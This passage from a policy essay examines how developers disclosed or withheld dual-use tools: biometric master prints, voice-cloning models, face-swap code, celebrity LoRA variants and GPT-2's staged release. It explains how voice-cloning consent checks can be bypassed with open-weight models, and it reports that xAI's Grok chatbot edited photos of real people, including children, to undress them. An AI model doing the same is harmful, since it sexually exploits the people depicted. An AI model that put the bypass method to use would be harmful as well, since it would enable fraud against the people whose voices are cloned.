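Microsoft's researchers handled the DNA-screening flaw through coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the product's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it. They agree on a publication date, say 90 days away, and the maker uses the time to prepare and distribute a fix. The finder then publishes, sometimes without the working attack code. If the maker ignores the report, the finder can publish anyway, which gives the maker a reason to act. Coordinated disclosure normally determines only who learns of a flaw first and how long before everyone else, whereas biology's reviewers may decide that a method should never be published.

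The biometrics researchers appear to have made little use of private warnings. Bontrager and colleagues named the matchers they had fooled, so they knew whom to warn, but they do not report warning anyone. Shmelkin and colleagues do not report a warning either, and neither paper offers the code for download. Paik and colleagues released minimal code that they consider insufficient for attacking real systems, but they do not mention warning Amazon. Any of these teams may have sent a private warning without reporting it.

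An advance warning would have suited the Amazon case well, because Amazon runs the matcher on its own servers and could change it for every customer at once. Paik and colleagues propose adding small random errors to the service's scores, which would make it harder for an attacker to learn where faces cluster. Amazon could have tested that fix before the paper appeared.

The fingerprint weakness is harder to repair because it comes from small sensors and multiple stored prints, which many manufacturers use. Judging by the table above, an update that tightened the threshold would help a great deal, but it would also lock out more owners. A larger sensor would require a new phone. Whoever found the weakness would have had to warn a whole industry, as Microsoft's researchers did, and a secret shared that widely is hard to keep. A version of the DeepMasterPrints paper was already online in 2017,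 so there was little left to withhold when the conference gave it a prize in 2018.

### What changed afterwards

Bontrager said in 2018 that most systems did not check whether a fingerprint came from a real person or a replica. In 2023, Chen and He described such checks as common on phones. Bontrager wanted manufacturers to move in this direction, but they already had reason to, because people had long known how to copy a particular person's print onto a fake finger.

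The timing suggests that the attack papers don deserve much credit for face matchers' resistance to master faces. Two of the six matchers that resisted master faces in Terhörst and colleagues' tests date from 2019 and 2020, before the Tel Aviv paper. Their designers were trying to tell people apart more accurately, and this also made the matchers resistant to master faces.

None of these studies describes a criminal who used a master print or a master face, but that is weak evidence, because they are laboratory studies and the owner of a stolen phone would rarely learn how a thief had unlocked it. There has probably been little misuse so far, because a master print or face is unlikely to work against any one victim, and a thief who watches someone type a passcode doesn't need one. Someone who can try thousands of accounts remotely, and doesn't care which of them opens, could have a better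 chance of success, unless each login also requires a device that the customer holds, as it does under NIST's standard.

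## Voice cloning models that were withheld and those that were released

Unlike an attacker with a master face, who takes whatever account it opens, someone who clones a voice usually wants to deceive a particular person, such as a grandmother or a company's accountant, and often does not need to fool matching software. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all built models that could copy a voice from a few seconds of speech but did not release them to the public. Start-ups and individual programmers released similar tools, in one case within weeks. Each developer decided for itself whether to release its model, usually after finishing it.

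### How a few seconds of speech become a voice

Speech programs that could use many voices once needed tens of minutes of recordings from each speaker. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes how a team at Google cut this to about five seconds by dividing the work among three neural networks.

The first network learned to tell whether two recordings came from the same person, using 36 million short recordings of 18,000 people. It reduces any recording to a list of 256 numbers, and recordings of one person produce similar lists. A voice matcher's template works in the same way, and this part of the cloning system came from research on recognising voices. The second network takes the list and a text and produces a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment. The third turns the spectrogram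 into sound. None of the three needs retraining for a new voice.

The cloned voices sounded natural but only moderately like their targets. On a similarity scale from 1 to 5, listeners gave 3.28 to clones of people whose voices were not in the training data, 4.67 to pairs of real recordings of the same person, and 2.25 to pairs of different people of the same gender. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that someone could use the system to impersonate a person without consent, and said they had verified that the generated voices were easy to distinguish from real ones.

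*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented Microsoft's VALL-E, which can imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. VALL-E continues a recording much as a chatbot continues a text. First, a codec, a program that compresses audio, cuts each second of sound into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight codes, so a three-second sample becomes 1,800 codes. VALL-E then predicts which codes would follow if the same person read a new text aloud, and the codec turns them back into sound.

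In symbols, let S be the sample's codes, x the speech sounds in the new text, and C the codes to predict. C has eight layers, C₁ to C₈, each with one code per frame, and aₜ is the code for frame t in the first layer. VALL-E estimates

p(C | x, S) = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | a₁…aₜ₋₁, S₁, x) × ∏ⱼ₌₂…₈ p(Cⱼ | C₁…Cⱼ₋₁, S, x)

The first product describes a model that predicts the first-layer codes frame by frame, in order. These codes carry broad properties such as who is speaking. The second describes a model that adds the other seven layers, each for all frames at once, for fine detail.

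Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English speech, while earlier systems had used at most 600. On one of two test sets, listeners found its output about as natural as real recordings. VALL-E also kept the emotion and background acoustics of the voice sample it was given, which could help a scammer who has a clip of the person they are imitating sounding upset. According to *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025), systems built on codecs now typically follow VALL-E's design.

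### What each developer released

Corentin Jemine, a student at the University of Liège, made the first open copy of the Google system and put his code and trained weights online in 2019. Microsoft published papers and audio samples for VALL-E and its successor but no trained model, and Meta did the same with Voicebox. OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to Voice Engine. ElevenLabs, a start-up, opened a website where anyone could clone a voice. Resemble AI's Chatterbox and Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS are open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves.

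| System | Speech needed | What the public got | What the developer held back, and why | Comparable public system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google speaker transfer, June 2018 | About 5 seconds | Paper, audio samples | Code, weights and private training recordings; the paper noted the risk of impersonation | Jemine's copy, about 12 months later |
| Jemine's copy, June 2019 | About 5 seconds | Code and weights | Nothing needed to run it | Itself |
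| VALL-E, January 2023 | 3 seconds | Paper, audio samples | Trained model; risk of impersonation and of fooling voice identification | ElevenLabs, less than 1 month later |
| ElevenLabs, January 2023 | About 1 minute | Online service | Weights; the company sells access | Itself |
| Voicebox, June 2023 | 2 seconds | Paper, audio samples | Code and weights; risk of misuse | ElevenLabs, public for 5 months |
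| Voice Engine, March 2024 | 15 seconds | Announcement, audio samples, preset voices | Cloning, except for chosen partners; risk of misuse, especially in an election year | ElevenLabs, public for 14 months |
| VALL-E 2, June 2024 | 3 seconds | Paper, audio samples | Trained model; same risks as VALL-E | ElevenLabs, public for 17 months |
| Chatterbox, May 2025 | A few seconds | Code and weights | Nothing needed to run it | Itself |
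| Qwen3-TTS, January 2026 | 3 seconds | Paper, code and weights | Nothing needed to run it | Itself |

The released and withheld systems were only loosely comparable. ElevenLabs' first service needed about twenty times as much recorded speech as VALL-E to copy a voice. That difference matters little if the target posts videos online, but it could protect someone whose only public recording is a voicemail greeting. The withheld models may also have been better. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes its model as the first to match human speech when copying an unfamiliar voice, but outsiders could not test this without access to the model.

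Google's and Microsoft's leads were the shortest, and they ended for different reasons. Jemine rebuilt Google's published design using public recordings instead of Google's private ones. Withholding the code and weights probably delayed this copy, but the paper made it possible. ElevenLabs opened its service so soon after Microsoft's VALL-E paper that it must have already developed its own system. Withholding the paper as well would therefore not have delayed the launch.

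Microsoft released a voice model, VibeVoice, in August 2025, then removed the code about two weeks later because people had used it in ways Microsoft had not intended. By then others had made copies, a problem Kapoor and colleagues describe with all released weights.

*V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study of the risks of synthetic speech, finds that open models that run on a user's own machine now offer state-of-the-art quality. Developers now routinely warn of misuse. The *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), for example, acknowledges that its new system may enable impersonation, speech made without the speaker's consent, and attacks on voice matchers.

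### The early abuse of ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs opened its test version to the public on 23 January 2023, according to Gizmodo. By 29 January, users of the anonymous forum 4chan were posting clips in which cloned celebrity voices made racist and violent remarks. Vice found one that sounded like the actor Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf*. The company had just announced its first $2 million of investment. If a firm this small could offer voice cloning, large companies could not keep it from the public by withholding their own models.

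The evidence tying the clips to ElevenLabs is strong, though partly circumstantial. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) reports that one post with many of the clips contained a link to the service, and that some forum users claimed the firm had banned them. ElevenLabs said it had found an "increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases", but did not identify them.

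The company could respond quickly because the model ran on its own servers. It said publicly that it could trace any clip to a user, and considered asking for payment details or identity documents, or checking every cloning request by hand. On 1 February it announced that it would stop free users from creating custom voices, offer a tool for detecting AI-generated audio, and ban accounts reported for harmful content, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023).

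These measures worked better against anonymous pranks than against planned deception. Charging for the service deters people with little motive and leaves payment records that can help identify the others, but it does not show whether the speaker agreed to have their voice cloned.

### The New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received an automated call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Justin Brookman, head of technology policy at the consumer group Consumer Reports, testified to a US Senate committee that a political consultant and a magician had made the voice with ElevenLabs software (*Statement of Justin Brookman*, 2025). The security company Pindrop had published its own identification of the software on 25 January 2024, within days of the call.

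The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal the next month, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes. The rule gives authorities another way to punish people who make such calls, but only if they can find them.

Both incidents involved a finished commercial product, which fits Ovadya and Whittlestone's view that ready-made tools make misuse possible for people with little skill. But the known cases may overstate how often misuse involves such products. ElevenLabs keeps records of what each user makes, whereas someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no such record, so investigators are more likely to identify a hosted tool.

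In many other cases the tool is unknown. Brookman describes a case reported in 2019, in which the managing director of a British energy company wired $240,000 to Hungary after a call from someone who sounded like his boss, but does not name the software. Reports from families are even harder to interpret. Consumer Reports collected accounts from people who said a caller had sounded exactly like a grandson or daughter. But fraudsters impersonated relatives before voice cloning existed, and a frightened listener may hear a familiar voice in a stranger's sobbing, so some of these callers may not have used cloning software.

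The same accounts show that some of the scams were stopped without anyone needing to detect that the audio was synthetic. One woman checked a location app and saw that her daughter was at home. Another noticed that the caller had not used her grandson's usual name for her. A bank teller recognised a third scam, although the customer was sure of the voice and so did not believe it was fraud.

### Consent checks and watermarks

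A voice cloning service can ask for proof that the speaker agreed to the cloning. In one common check, the speaker must read aloud a sentence that the service displays. Someone who has only a clip of the speaker from social media cannot supply a recording of that sentence in the speaker's voice. The service has to check the voice as well as the words, because a different person could read the sentence.

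In March 2025, Consumer Reports published a test of six low-cost voice cloning services. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available recordings and succeeded easily with four of them: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. According to Brookman, these four asked users only to tick a box or similarly declare that they had the right to use the voice. Descript and Resemble AI required a particular spoken phrase. Consumer Reports concluded in its announcement, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, that the other four had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

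A second weakness was that Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo and Descript opened accounts for anyone who gave a name, an email address or both. Descript checked consent, but it therefore had little information for tracing a customer who got past the check. ElevenLabs asked customers for more information, but two years after the 4chan episode its cloning tool still accepted the employee's voice without proof of consent.

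The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students prepared for the advocacy group to send to US regulators, alleges that Speechify now asks users to read a script but does not check what they say against it. Users could reportedly say anything, or skip the reading by uploading a file. The testers cloned Biden's voice from a recorded speech and recreated the New Hampshire message. They also produced audio for a family-emergency scam, including a request for bail money. Cloning was available on a plan advertised at $19 a month. The complaint presents only one side's case, but anyone with an account could repeat its tests.

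Other safeguards act at different points:

- A watermark is a signal hidden in the audio that software can later find. It can help investigators trace a clip, but someone listening on a telephone will not hear it.
- A "no-go voice list" blocks voices that are too close to those of prominent people. It might have stopped the Biden clone, but would not help an ordinary family.
- A text filter refuses phrases common in scams. It would have to recognise a request for bail money without blocking a crime drama.

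Consumer Reports recommended all of these, along with taking customers' credit card details so that the company could trace fraudulent audio.

Open-weight models weaken even a good consent check. A scammer could use one to make the target's voice read the required sentence, then upload that recording to a better commercial service. Resemble AI, which passed this part of the Consumer Reports test, released Chatterbox two months later. Its code adds a watermark to every clip, but a programmer running the model at home can delete that step and faces no consent check. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged to Claburn of The Register that open-source tools complicate matters, but still wanted companies to adopt safeguards. Her position is reasonable if most scammers choose the easiest tool. Brookman believes they overwhelmingly use tools already on the market, but he bases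 this on reported cases, not a count.

### What the fraud figures count

Americans made more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025 to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Reported losses were $3.5 billion, nearly 20% more than the year before (FTC, 2026). Critics of voice cloning often quote this total, which covers all impersonation by text, email or telephone. Reports of government impersonation rose by 40%, partly because of text messages demanding unpaid road tolls.

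The FTC also found that imposter losses had nearly tripled since 2020, and cloning became cheap over the same period. But reported losses to all fraud grew by about 25% in 2025, faster than losses to imposters. If cloned voices were driving the overall increase, imposter losses would probably have grown faster than the total, although a fall in some other imposter scam could hide a rise in cloned calls.

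The FBI's figures come closer to the question. It counted AI-related losses for the first time in its report on 2025, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) points out. The FBI (2026) received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all the internet crime losses reported to it. The largest and most relevant categories were these:

| Type of scam | AI-related complaints | Losses | Where voice imitation may come in |
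|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632 million | Fake endorsements by celebrities or executives |
| Business payment fraud | 135 | $30 million | Calls requesting a transfer, though many cases use only email |
| Romance and false trust | 626 | $19 million | Calls from a supposed relative in distress |
| Employment | 691 | $13 million | Disguised voices in online job interviews |

Investment scams account for 71% of the losses. Many of them use AI to write thousands of chat messages, but the FBI does not report how many also use a cloned voice. Losses to "distress" scams, which include calls imitating a relative, came to just over $5 million. It is unclear from the FBI's wording whether all of those losses involved AI.

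These numbers probably exclude many cases because victims may not know that a voice was synthetic. The FBI argues that victims must often be unaware, since investment losses exceeded $8 billion in total but only $632 million was linked to AI. This comparison is weak evidence, however, because most of the remaining scams may not have used AI.

The Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI figure, the same ratio as in the group's estimate for all online crime. The group therefore seems to assume that victims report AI scams as often as other online crimes, but they may not if they never notice the AI.

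Nobody can tell from these totals what withholding a model achieved. If OpenAI had released Voice Engine to everyone and losses to distress scams had doubled as a result, the extra $5 million would have been about 1% of the increase in imposter losses that the FTC recorded between 2024 and 2025. A change in losses to toll-text scams alone could have obscured it. The FBI also has no AI-related total for earlier years, which rules out comparing losses before and after a particular release.

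Even a perfect count of cloned-voice frauds would not identify the software used, so it could not show whether fraudsters who were denied Voice Engine gave up or used ElevenLabs instead. Investigators could learn more by collecting recordings of scam calls and using watermarks, company records and audio analysis to identify the software that made them. Voicemail messages and robocalls would be the easiest to collect, since few people record an unexpected call that seems to come from a relative. If most clones came from services without consent checks, better checks would probably do more good than withholding another model.

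### The argument over holding a model back

OpenAI made the fullest public case for restraint in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). The company said it would preview Voice Engine but not release it widely, so that society could prepare. It wanted banks to stop verifying customers by voice, governments to consider protections for people's voices, the public to learn about deceptive audio, and developers to improve methods for tracing it. It also wanted to learn from small trials before deciding on a wider release.

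The trials were a form of managed access. Partners had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use. The trials preserved some benefits that are often said to be lost when a model is withheld. For example, doctors at a Rhode Island health system restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour using a video from a school project. The model could do this because it needed only a short sample, which would also let a fraudster clone someone's voice from one social media post.

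The obvious reply is that fraudsters did not need OpenAI. Entrepreneur reports that ElevenLabs was already open to the public and valued at $1.1 billion two months before the announcement. Anyone OpenAI refused could immediately become a customer there. Shevlane and Dafoe want developers in this situation to ask what rule the whole field should follow. But even if most large companies had kept such a rule, ElevenLabs, a start-up whose business was selling voices, would still have had to agree to it.

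The reply is less convincing about scale. OpenAI could have offered voice cloning to ChatGPT's enormous audience, including many people who would never have looked for a specialist service. Some of them might have tried a prank or a fraud because the tool was there. That is a good reason to restrict a product with many users, even when competitors offer something similar, but a much weaker reason to restrict a research model that only specialists could install.

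The value of a delay also depends on what people do with the time. Banks can replace voice checks, and families can agree to call back on a known number. NIST's standard already forbids voice checks for the logins it covers. OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022, before ElevenLabs opened its service, but did not publicly advise phasing out voice checks until it announced the model in March 2024. By then, people had been able to buy cloned voices and try them on those checks for more than a year.

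## Face-swapping code and the sites that distribute it

A sexual deepfake, a synthetic image or video that shows an identifiable person in a sexual way, can hurt that person even when every viewer knows it is fake, whereas a cloned voice on the telephone does harm only if somebody believes it. *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which victims suffered anxiety, illness and job loss, and a 2019 survey that classed 96% of online deepfakes as non-consensual pornography. Detectors and watermarks can expose a forgery, but they do little for these victims, for whom the number of people able to make such images matters more.

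### From a demonstration to code on Reddit

In 2016 researchers in Germany and the United States demonstrated Face2Face, which lets someone with an ordinary webcam control the expressions of a person in a YouTube video. Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, who posted a copy of their paper *Face2Face* online in 2020, describe the shape of any face as

shape = average face + E₁α + E₂δ

Here α is a list of 80 numbers describing a person's features, δ is a list of 76 numbers describing their current expression, and E₁ and E₂ turn these lists into changes in the face's shape. The software first estimates α for the target, the person in the video, from several frames. It then tracks δ for both the target and the actor, and calculates the δ that would give the target the actor's expression. Finally, it redraws the target's face under the original lighting and fills in the mouth with the best match from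 elsewhere in the same video. The target's α stays the same, so the target remains recognisable while the actor controls the expression.

The Face2Face team had dubbing and video calls with translators in mind, but it also wanted the changes to be "virtually impossible to notice", so a reviewer could easily have foreseen misuse. But three years later Face2Face had still not become an easy-to-use product, and Ovadya and Whittlestone thought that people who wanted to misuse it would struggle to hire engineers who could build one.

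Amateurs got their tool from an anonymous Reddit user, who in 2017 posted working code that replaces one person's face with another's. In programs of this type, one neural network compresses pictures of both people into short lists of numbers, and two others each learn to rebuild one person's face from those numbers. To make the swap, the program compresses a picture of one person and sends the numbers to the other person's network, which produces the second person's face with the first person's expression.

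Reddit later banned the forum where the code had appeared, under a rule against involuntary pornography. By then the code had spread to the software-development site GitHub and become the basis of many open-source projects. In 2019 Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote that the face-swapping application was easier for non-experts to use than Face2Face, but that misusing it still took effort. Even so, people had already used such tools to harass journalists.

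### What the programmers thought they could control

Widder and colleagues interviewed eleven people who developed, moderated or used one of the projects descended from the Reddit code. All were men, with a median of seven years' programming experience and two years with the project. The researchers chose this project because it had publicly opposed unethical uses, and its leaders helped write the message that recruited volunteers. So the interviewees were probably more worried about misuse than most people who work on deepfakes.

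The project's leaders had discussed adding a watermark and a pornography filter, but rejected such restrictions because anyone can delete them from open-source code. One leader also feared that users would move to a copy of the project that had no rules or moderators. The project's licence lets people use the software for any purpose, and contributors thought it was too late to change this. Widder and colleagues agree that a change would now need the consent of many anonymous contributors, but point out that the leaders chose the licence themselves.

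The project's leaders tried to limit misuse mainly by refusing help. They banned people who asked how to make sexual deepfakes from the project's chat server, where more than 500 users were often online at once. One leader called this the best they could do, but admitted that people planning to make such deepfakes would not say so. Another sometimes learned of pornographic uses from automatic crash reports and overlooked them because the reports helped him improve the software.

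Many interviewees thought restraint was pointless because somebody else would build the same tools. One partly disagreed, saying that people who want to make pornography "just want the end result", so a built-in restriction would stop many of them even if good programmers could remove it. His argument is persuasive if most misusers have little skill, and the popularity of simpler tools since then suggests that most do have little skill.

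Some contributors also argued that more deepfakes would teach the public to distrust video. Such distrust might protect voters from a fake speech, but it does not help a woman whose face has been swapped into pornography. Open code has a more practical benefit, since anyone can inspect it, although inspection cannot reveal what people later do with the code. One contributor recalled a closed face-swapping program whose author had hidden software in it to mine cryptocurrency on users' computers.

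### VASA-1 and the limits of withholding a model

Microsoft's VASA-1, announced in April 2024, needs only one photograph and a recording of speech to produce a video of a person talking. In *VASA-1*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe training networks to separate a face's appearance and identity from its position and movement. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, then learned to produce movements that fit a recording. To make a video, the system applies these movements to the face in the photograph. After a delay of 0.17 seconds, it ran at 40 frames a second on a desktop computer with one graphics card, fast enough for a live call.

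Microsoft had "no plans to release an online demo, API, product, additional implementation details", according to Biometric Update, but its paper described the method fairly fully. Training took about ten days on a workstation with four graphics cards. A version trained on a tenth of the data still matched lips to speech better than three earlier systems, so a laboratory with a modest budget could attempt something similar. Seven months later, *JoyVASA* (2024) presented another system that animates portraits from audio, and cited Microsoft's paper. Withholding the model kept it from people who can only run finished software, but did much less to stop skilled groups from building their own.

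Withholding VASA-1 also made work harder for defenders. Xu and colleagues found that training on VASA-1's videos helped detectors recognise other kinds of forgery, but outside researchers could not generate such videos. The team's own detector distinguished VASA-1's output from real video with 97.8% accuracy. If its error rate is the same for both, a platform that used it to check a million videos, 1,000 of them fake, would catch 978 fakes and wrongly flag about 22,000 real videos.

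### Downloadable models of particular people

Free image models gave amateurs an easier method. Stable Diffusion, whose developers released its weights in 2022, makes pictures from written descriptions. Users can teach it a particular person's appearance with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of weights with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, the adapted model uses

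W′ = W + BA

where B might have 3,000 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 3,000 columns. Training then adjusts the 96,000 numbers in B and A instead of the nine million in W. Anyone who has the original model can download the addition and use it.

*Deepfakes on Demand*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), cites guides and model descriptions suggesting that 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a computer with a powerful graphics card could be enough to make such a variant. The study also counted the variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. By December 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022.

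They then examined 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer model family, on the hosting sites Civitai and Hugging Face. They classed about 2,080 as deepfake models based on their names and descriptions, and 96% of these depicted women. Not all the targets in the wider Civitai collection were famous; one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Uploads to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then 44% of the Flux LoRA variants on the site depicted identifiable people. The timing suggests a better free model attracted more people to the practice, although uploads were already growing.

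These figures are strong evidence that the tools were easy to get, but weaker evidence of what people did with them. Hawkins and colleagues made no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not measure how many images people made with each download or how many of those were sexual. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the Civitai variants "sexy" and far fewer "nude", but Civitai's rules against sexual depictions of real people gave uploaders a reason to avoid more explicit tags. The count also leaves out variants that people kept to themselves or shared in private groups.

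### Grok and the shift to finished products

At the end of 2025, people could make such pictures without downloading anything, because Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of people, including children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Mike Masnick of Techdirt writes that Musk drew attention to the trend by asking Grok for a bikini picture with his own face. As criticism grew, Musk warned that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences".

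Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X, the social network where Grok operates. A number of people are suing xAI over the images, and xAI has sued a user. Grok runs on xAI's servers, so the company could have refused the requests from the start, but hosting a model protects people only if the host refuses such requests.

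The table shows how the work left to the user shrank.

| Capability | What the public got | What a user still had to do | Evidence of use by non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face2Face, 2016 | Paper and demonstration | Build the software | No easy product after three years |
| Reddit face-swap code, 2017 | Working code | Set it up, collect footage, train it | Many successor projects; over 500 users often online in one |
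| Image-model variants, from 2022 | Weights for particular people | Download and run them | 14.9 million downloads by December 2024 |
| VASA-1, 2024 | Paper and samples | Build and train a similar system | None, since the public could not run it |
| Grok, late 2025 | Hosted chatbot | Upload a photograph and ask | Public trend, followed by arrests and lawsuits |

Working code made the practice possible for hobbyists, but judging by the Oxford figures, the largest documented growth came when users could download a model someone else had already trained. With Grok, users no longer needed a suitable computer either.

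### What removals achieved

Reddit's ban removed a place for users to meet, but the code remained available. Pressure on the open-source project had a clearer effect. After the press linked it to non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results and GitHub made visitors log in to see it. Its leaders then published their statements on acceptable use, deleted pornographic images from old discussions and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would lift the restriction. They complained that a rival project linked directly to a pornographic website and apparently faced no similar restrictions. Widder and colleagues did not measure whether any of this reduced the number of sexual deepfakes.

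The hosting sites also had different rules. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its pages, but it accepted models that could make such images if the sample pictures were modest. In the Oxford sample, 3.8% of variants on Hugging Face and 18.5% of those on Civitai depicted identifiable people. Hugging Face's stricter rule may explain part of this gap. However, the Civitai sample contained only LoRA variants, the usual type for depicting a particular person, so the comparison probably exaggerates the rule's effect.

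Civitai was more successful at blocking models it actively looked for. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to generate child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no variant built to make photorealistic pictures of children. Such models may still circulate elsewhere. In May 2025, after the Oxford count ended, Civitai banned all models of real people.

Acting against prolific uploaders could also reduce the supply. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded "Celebrity" variants, about half had uploaded only one. The other half had uploaded 96% of the variants, and one user had uploaded 975. Cutting off their tips would probably achieve little, since tips for all these variants totaled only about $1,500, or four cents per variant.

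MrDeepFakes, the largest site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 after a company it relied on withdrew its service. The closure made a large collection of videos harder to find, but the people who had made them still had their software. Measuring the closure's effect would require knowing how many of those people stopped and how many moved to other sites.

### Duties for platforms and bans on tools

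The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, gave platforms a year to prepare for requests to remove intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images, along with what an FTC letter calls "known identical copies", within 48 hours of a valid request. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088. In September the FTC published a guide for victims, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

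Asking a site to remove an image can limit how far it spreads, but the victim has to find it first. An altered copy may need another request, and someone who has a model of the victim can keep making new pictures.

On 20 May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image. In them it accused the companies of having no procedure for removal requests, but did not treat the tools as the violation. A company could apparently answer that complaint by adding a working procedure and keep offering its tool.

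Minnesota went further and banned the technology. In July 2026 xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick condemns nudify apps, but argues in Techdirt that the law is far too broad and that xAI has a good case. Any such ban must distinguish software designed to undress people from general image editors that can also do it. Britain has instead targeted the people who make the images. Hawkins and colleagues note that critics faulted its Online Safety Act for covering only the sharing of deepfakes, and that in 2025 the government announced plans to criminalize creating sexually explicit ones.

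By early December 2026, the American removal duties were less than seven months old. A count of removals would be a poor measure of their success, because it could rise either when platforms respond better or when abuse increases. Surveys of possible victims would be more informative. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake. Asking the same questions every year, in places with and without a new rule, could show whether the rule made a difference.

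### Whether review of the papers could have helped

Reviewers could have blocked publication of Face2Face without affecting the Reddit code, which used a different method and was posted by an anonymous programmer who did not need a journal's permission. A review might have made the idea of manipulating faces less well known, but film studios had already been replacing faces for years.

The risk from LoRA would have been even harder for a reviewer to recognize. Its inventors presented it in 2021 as a way to adapt language models with less computing power. To connect it with sexual deepfakes, a reviewer would have had to predict that other people would combine it with image models not yet available to the public. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the composition problem, in which two pieces of research that seem harmless separately can be dangerous together. They also describe a "slow drip"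 of small advances, none of which is clearly the one to stop.

Review would have been more likely to work just before the developers of Stable Diffusion and Flux released their weights. A reviewer could have tested how easily the model learned a real person's face from a few photographs, and asked the developer to remove sexual images from the training data. Hawkins and colleagues doubt that such filtering would do much, because users can put the missing material back with further training. Filtering would still have added work for people who only wanted the end result, unless someone else retrained the model and shared the file.

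A tester could have discovered the problem with Grok without such foresight, because nudify tools were already notorious. The tester could have given the chatbot a photograph of a consenting adult and asked it to undress the person. That test belongs in a company's checks before it launches or changes a product, and no journal or conference could have required it.

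## Staged release of GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Some developers test a model before its full launch and release it in stages so they can keep testing. Two well-documented cases are OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026. GPT-2 continues a piece of text, while Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Neither company built its model to forge identity markers, but both explained what they wanted the delay to achieve and published figures along the way, so outsiders can judge how well they used the time.

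### Four sizes of GPT-2 in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by number of parameters, or weights. Larger versions generally wrote more coherent text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI therefore released the smallest first and used what it learned to decide about the next. The company worried about fake news, automated abuse on social media, and people impersonating others by email.

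| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 | Also released |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | None reported | Paper describing the model |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Sample texts from all four sizes, for training detectors |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | Template agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | A detector for GPT-2's text |

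The credibility scores come from surveys by researchers at Cornell University, one of four institutions that studied the model in partnership with OpenAI. The partners signed a legal agreement, used a secure connection to the larger versions, or both. The score rose by 0.65 from the second size to the third, but by only 0.19 from the third to the largest. OpenAI said this small gain made it more willing to release the largest version. Staging let researchers measure how much risk each version added to what was already public, which a single release could not have done. However, the score measures only how believable a text is, and OpenAI had also feared that GPT-2 would make disinformation cheaper to produce.

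Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained copies of GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing and found that the copies could produce consistent propaganda. OpenAI's best detector recognised the largest version's text about 95% of the time, but OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. Training GPT-2 further on a particular kind of text, as the Middlebury researchers did, made its output harder to detect.

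OpenAI also watched public websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse, but almost no explicit plans and no clear sign that anyone was sharing malicious code. These people showed little technical understanding, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues blamed press coverage of the original announcement for the interest, an example of the attention hazard that Ovadya and Whittlestone describe. The monitoring could reveal little about skilled groups that don't plan in public, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

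### Copies before the last release

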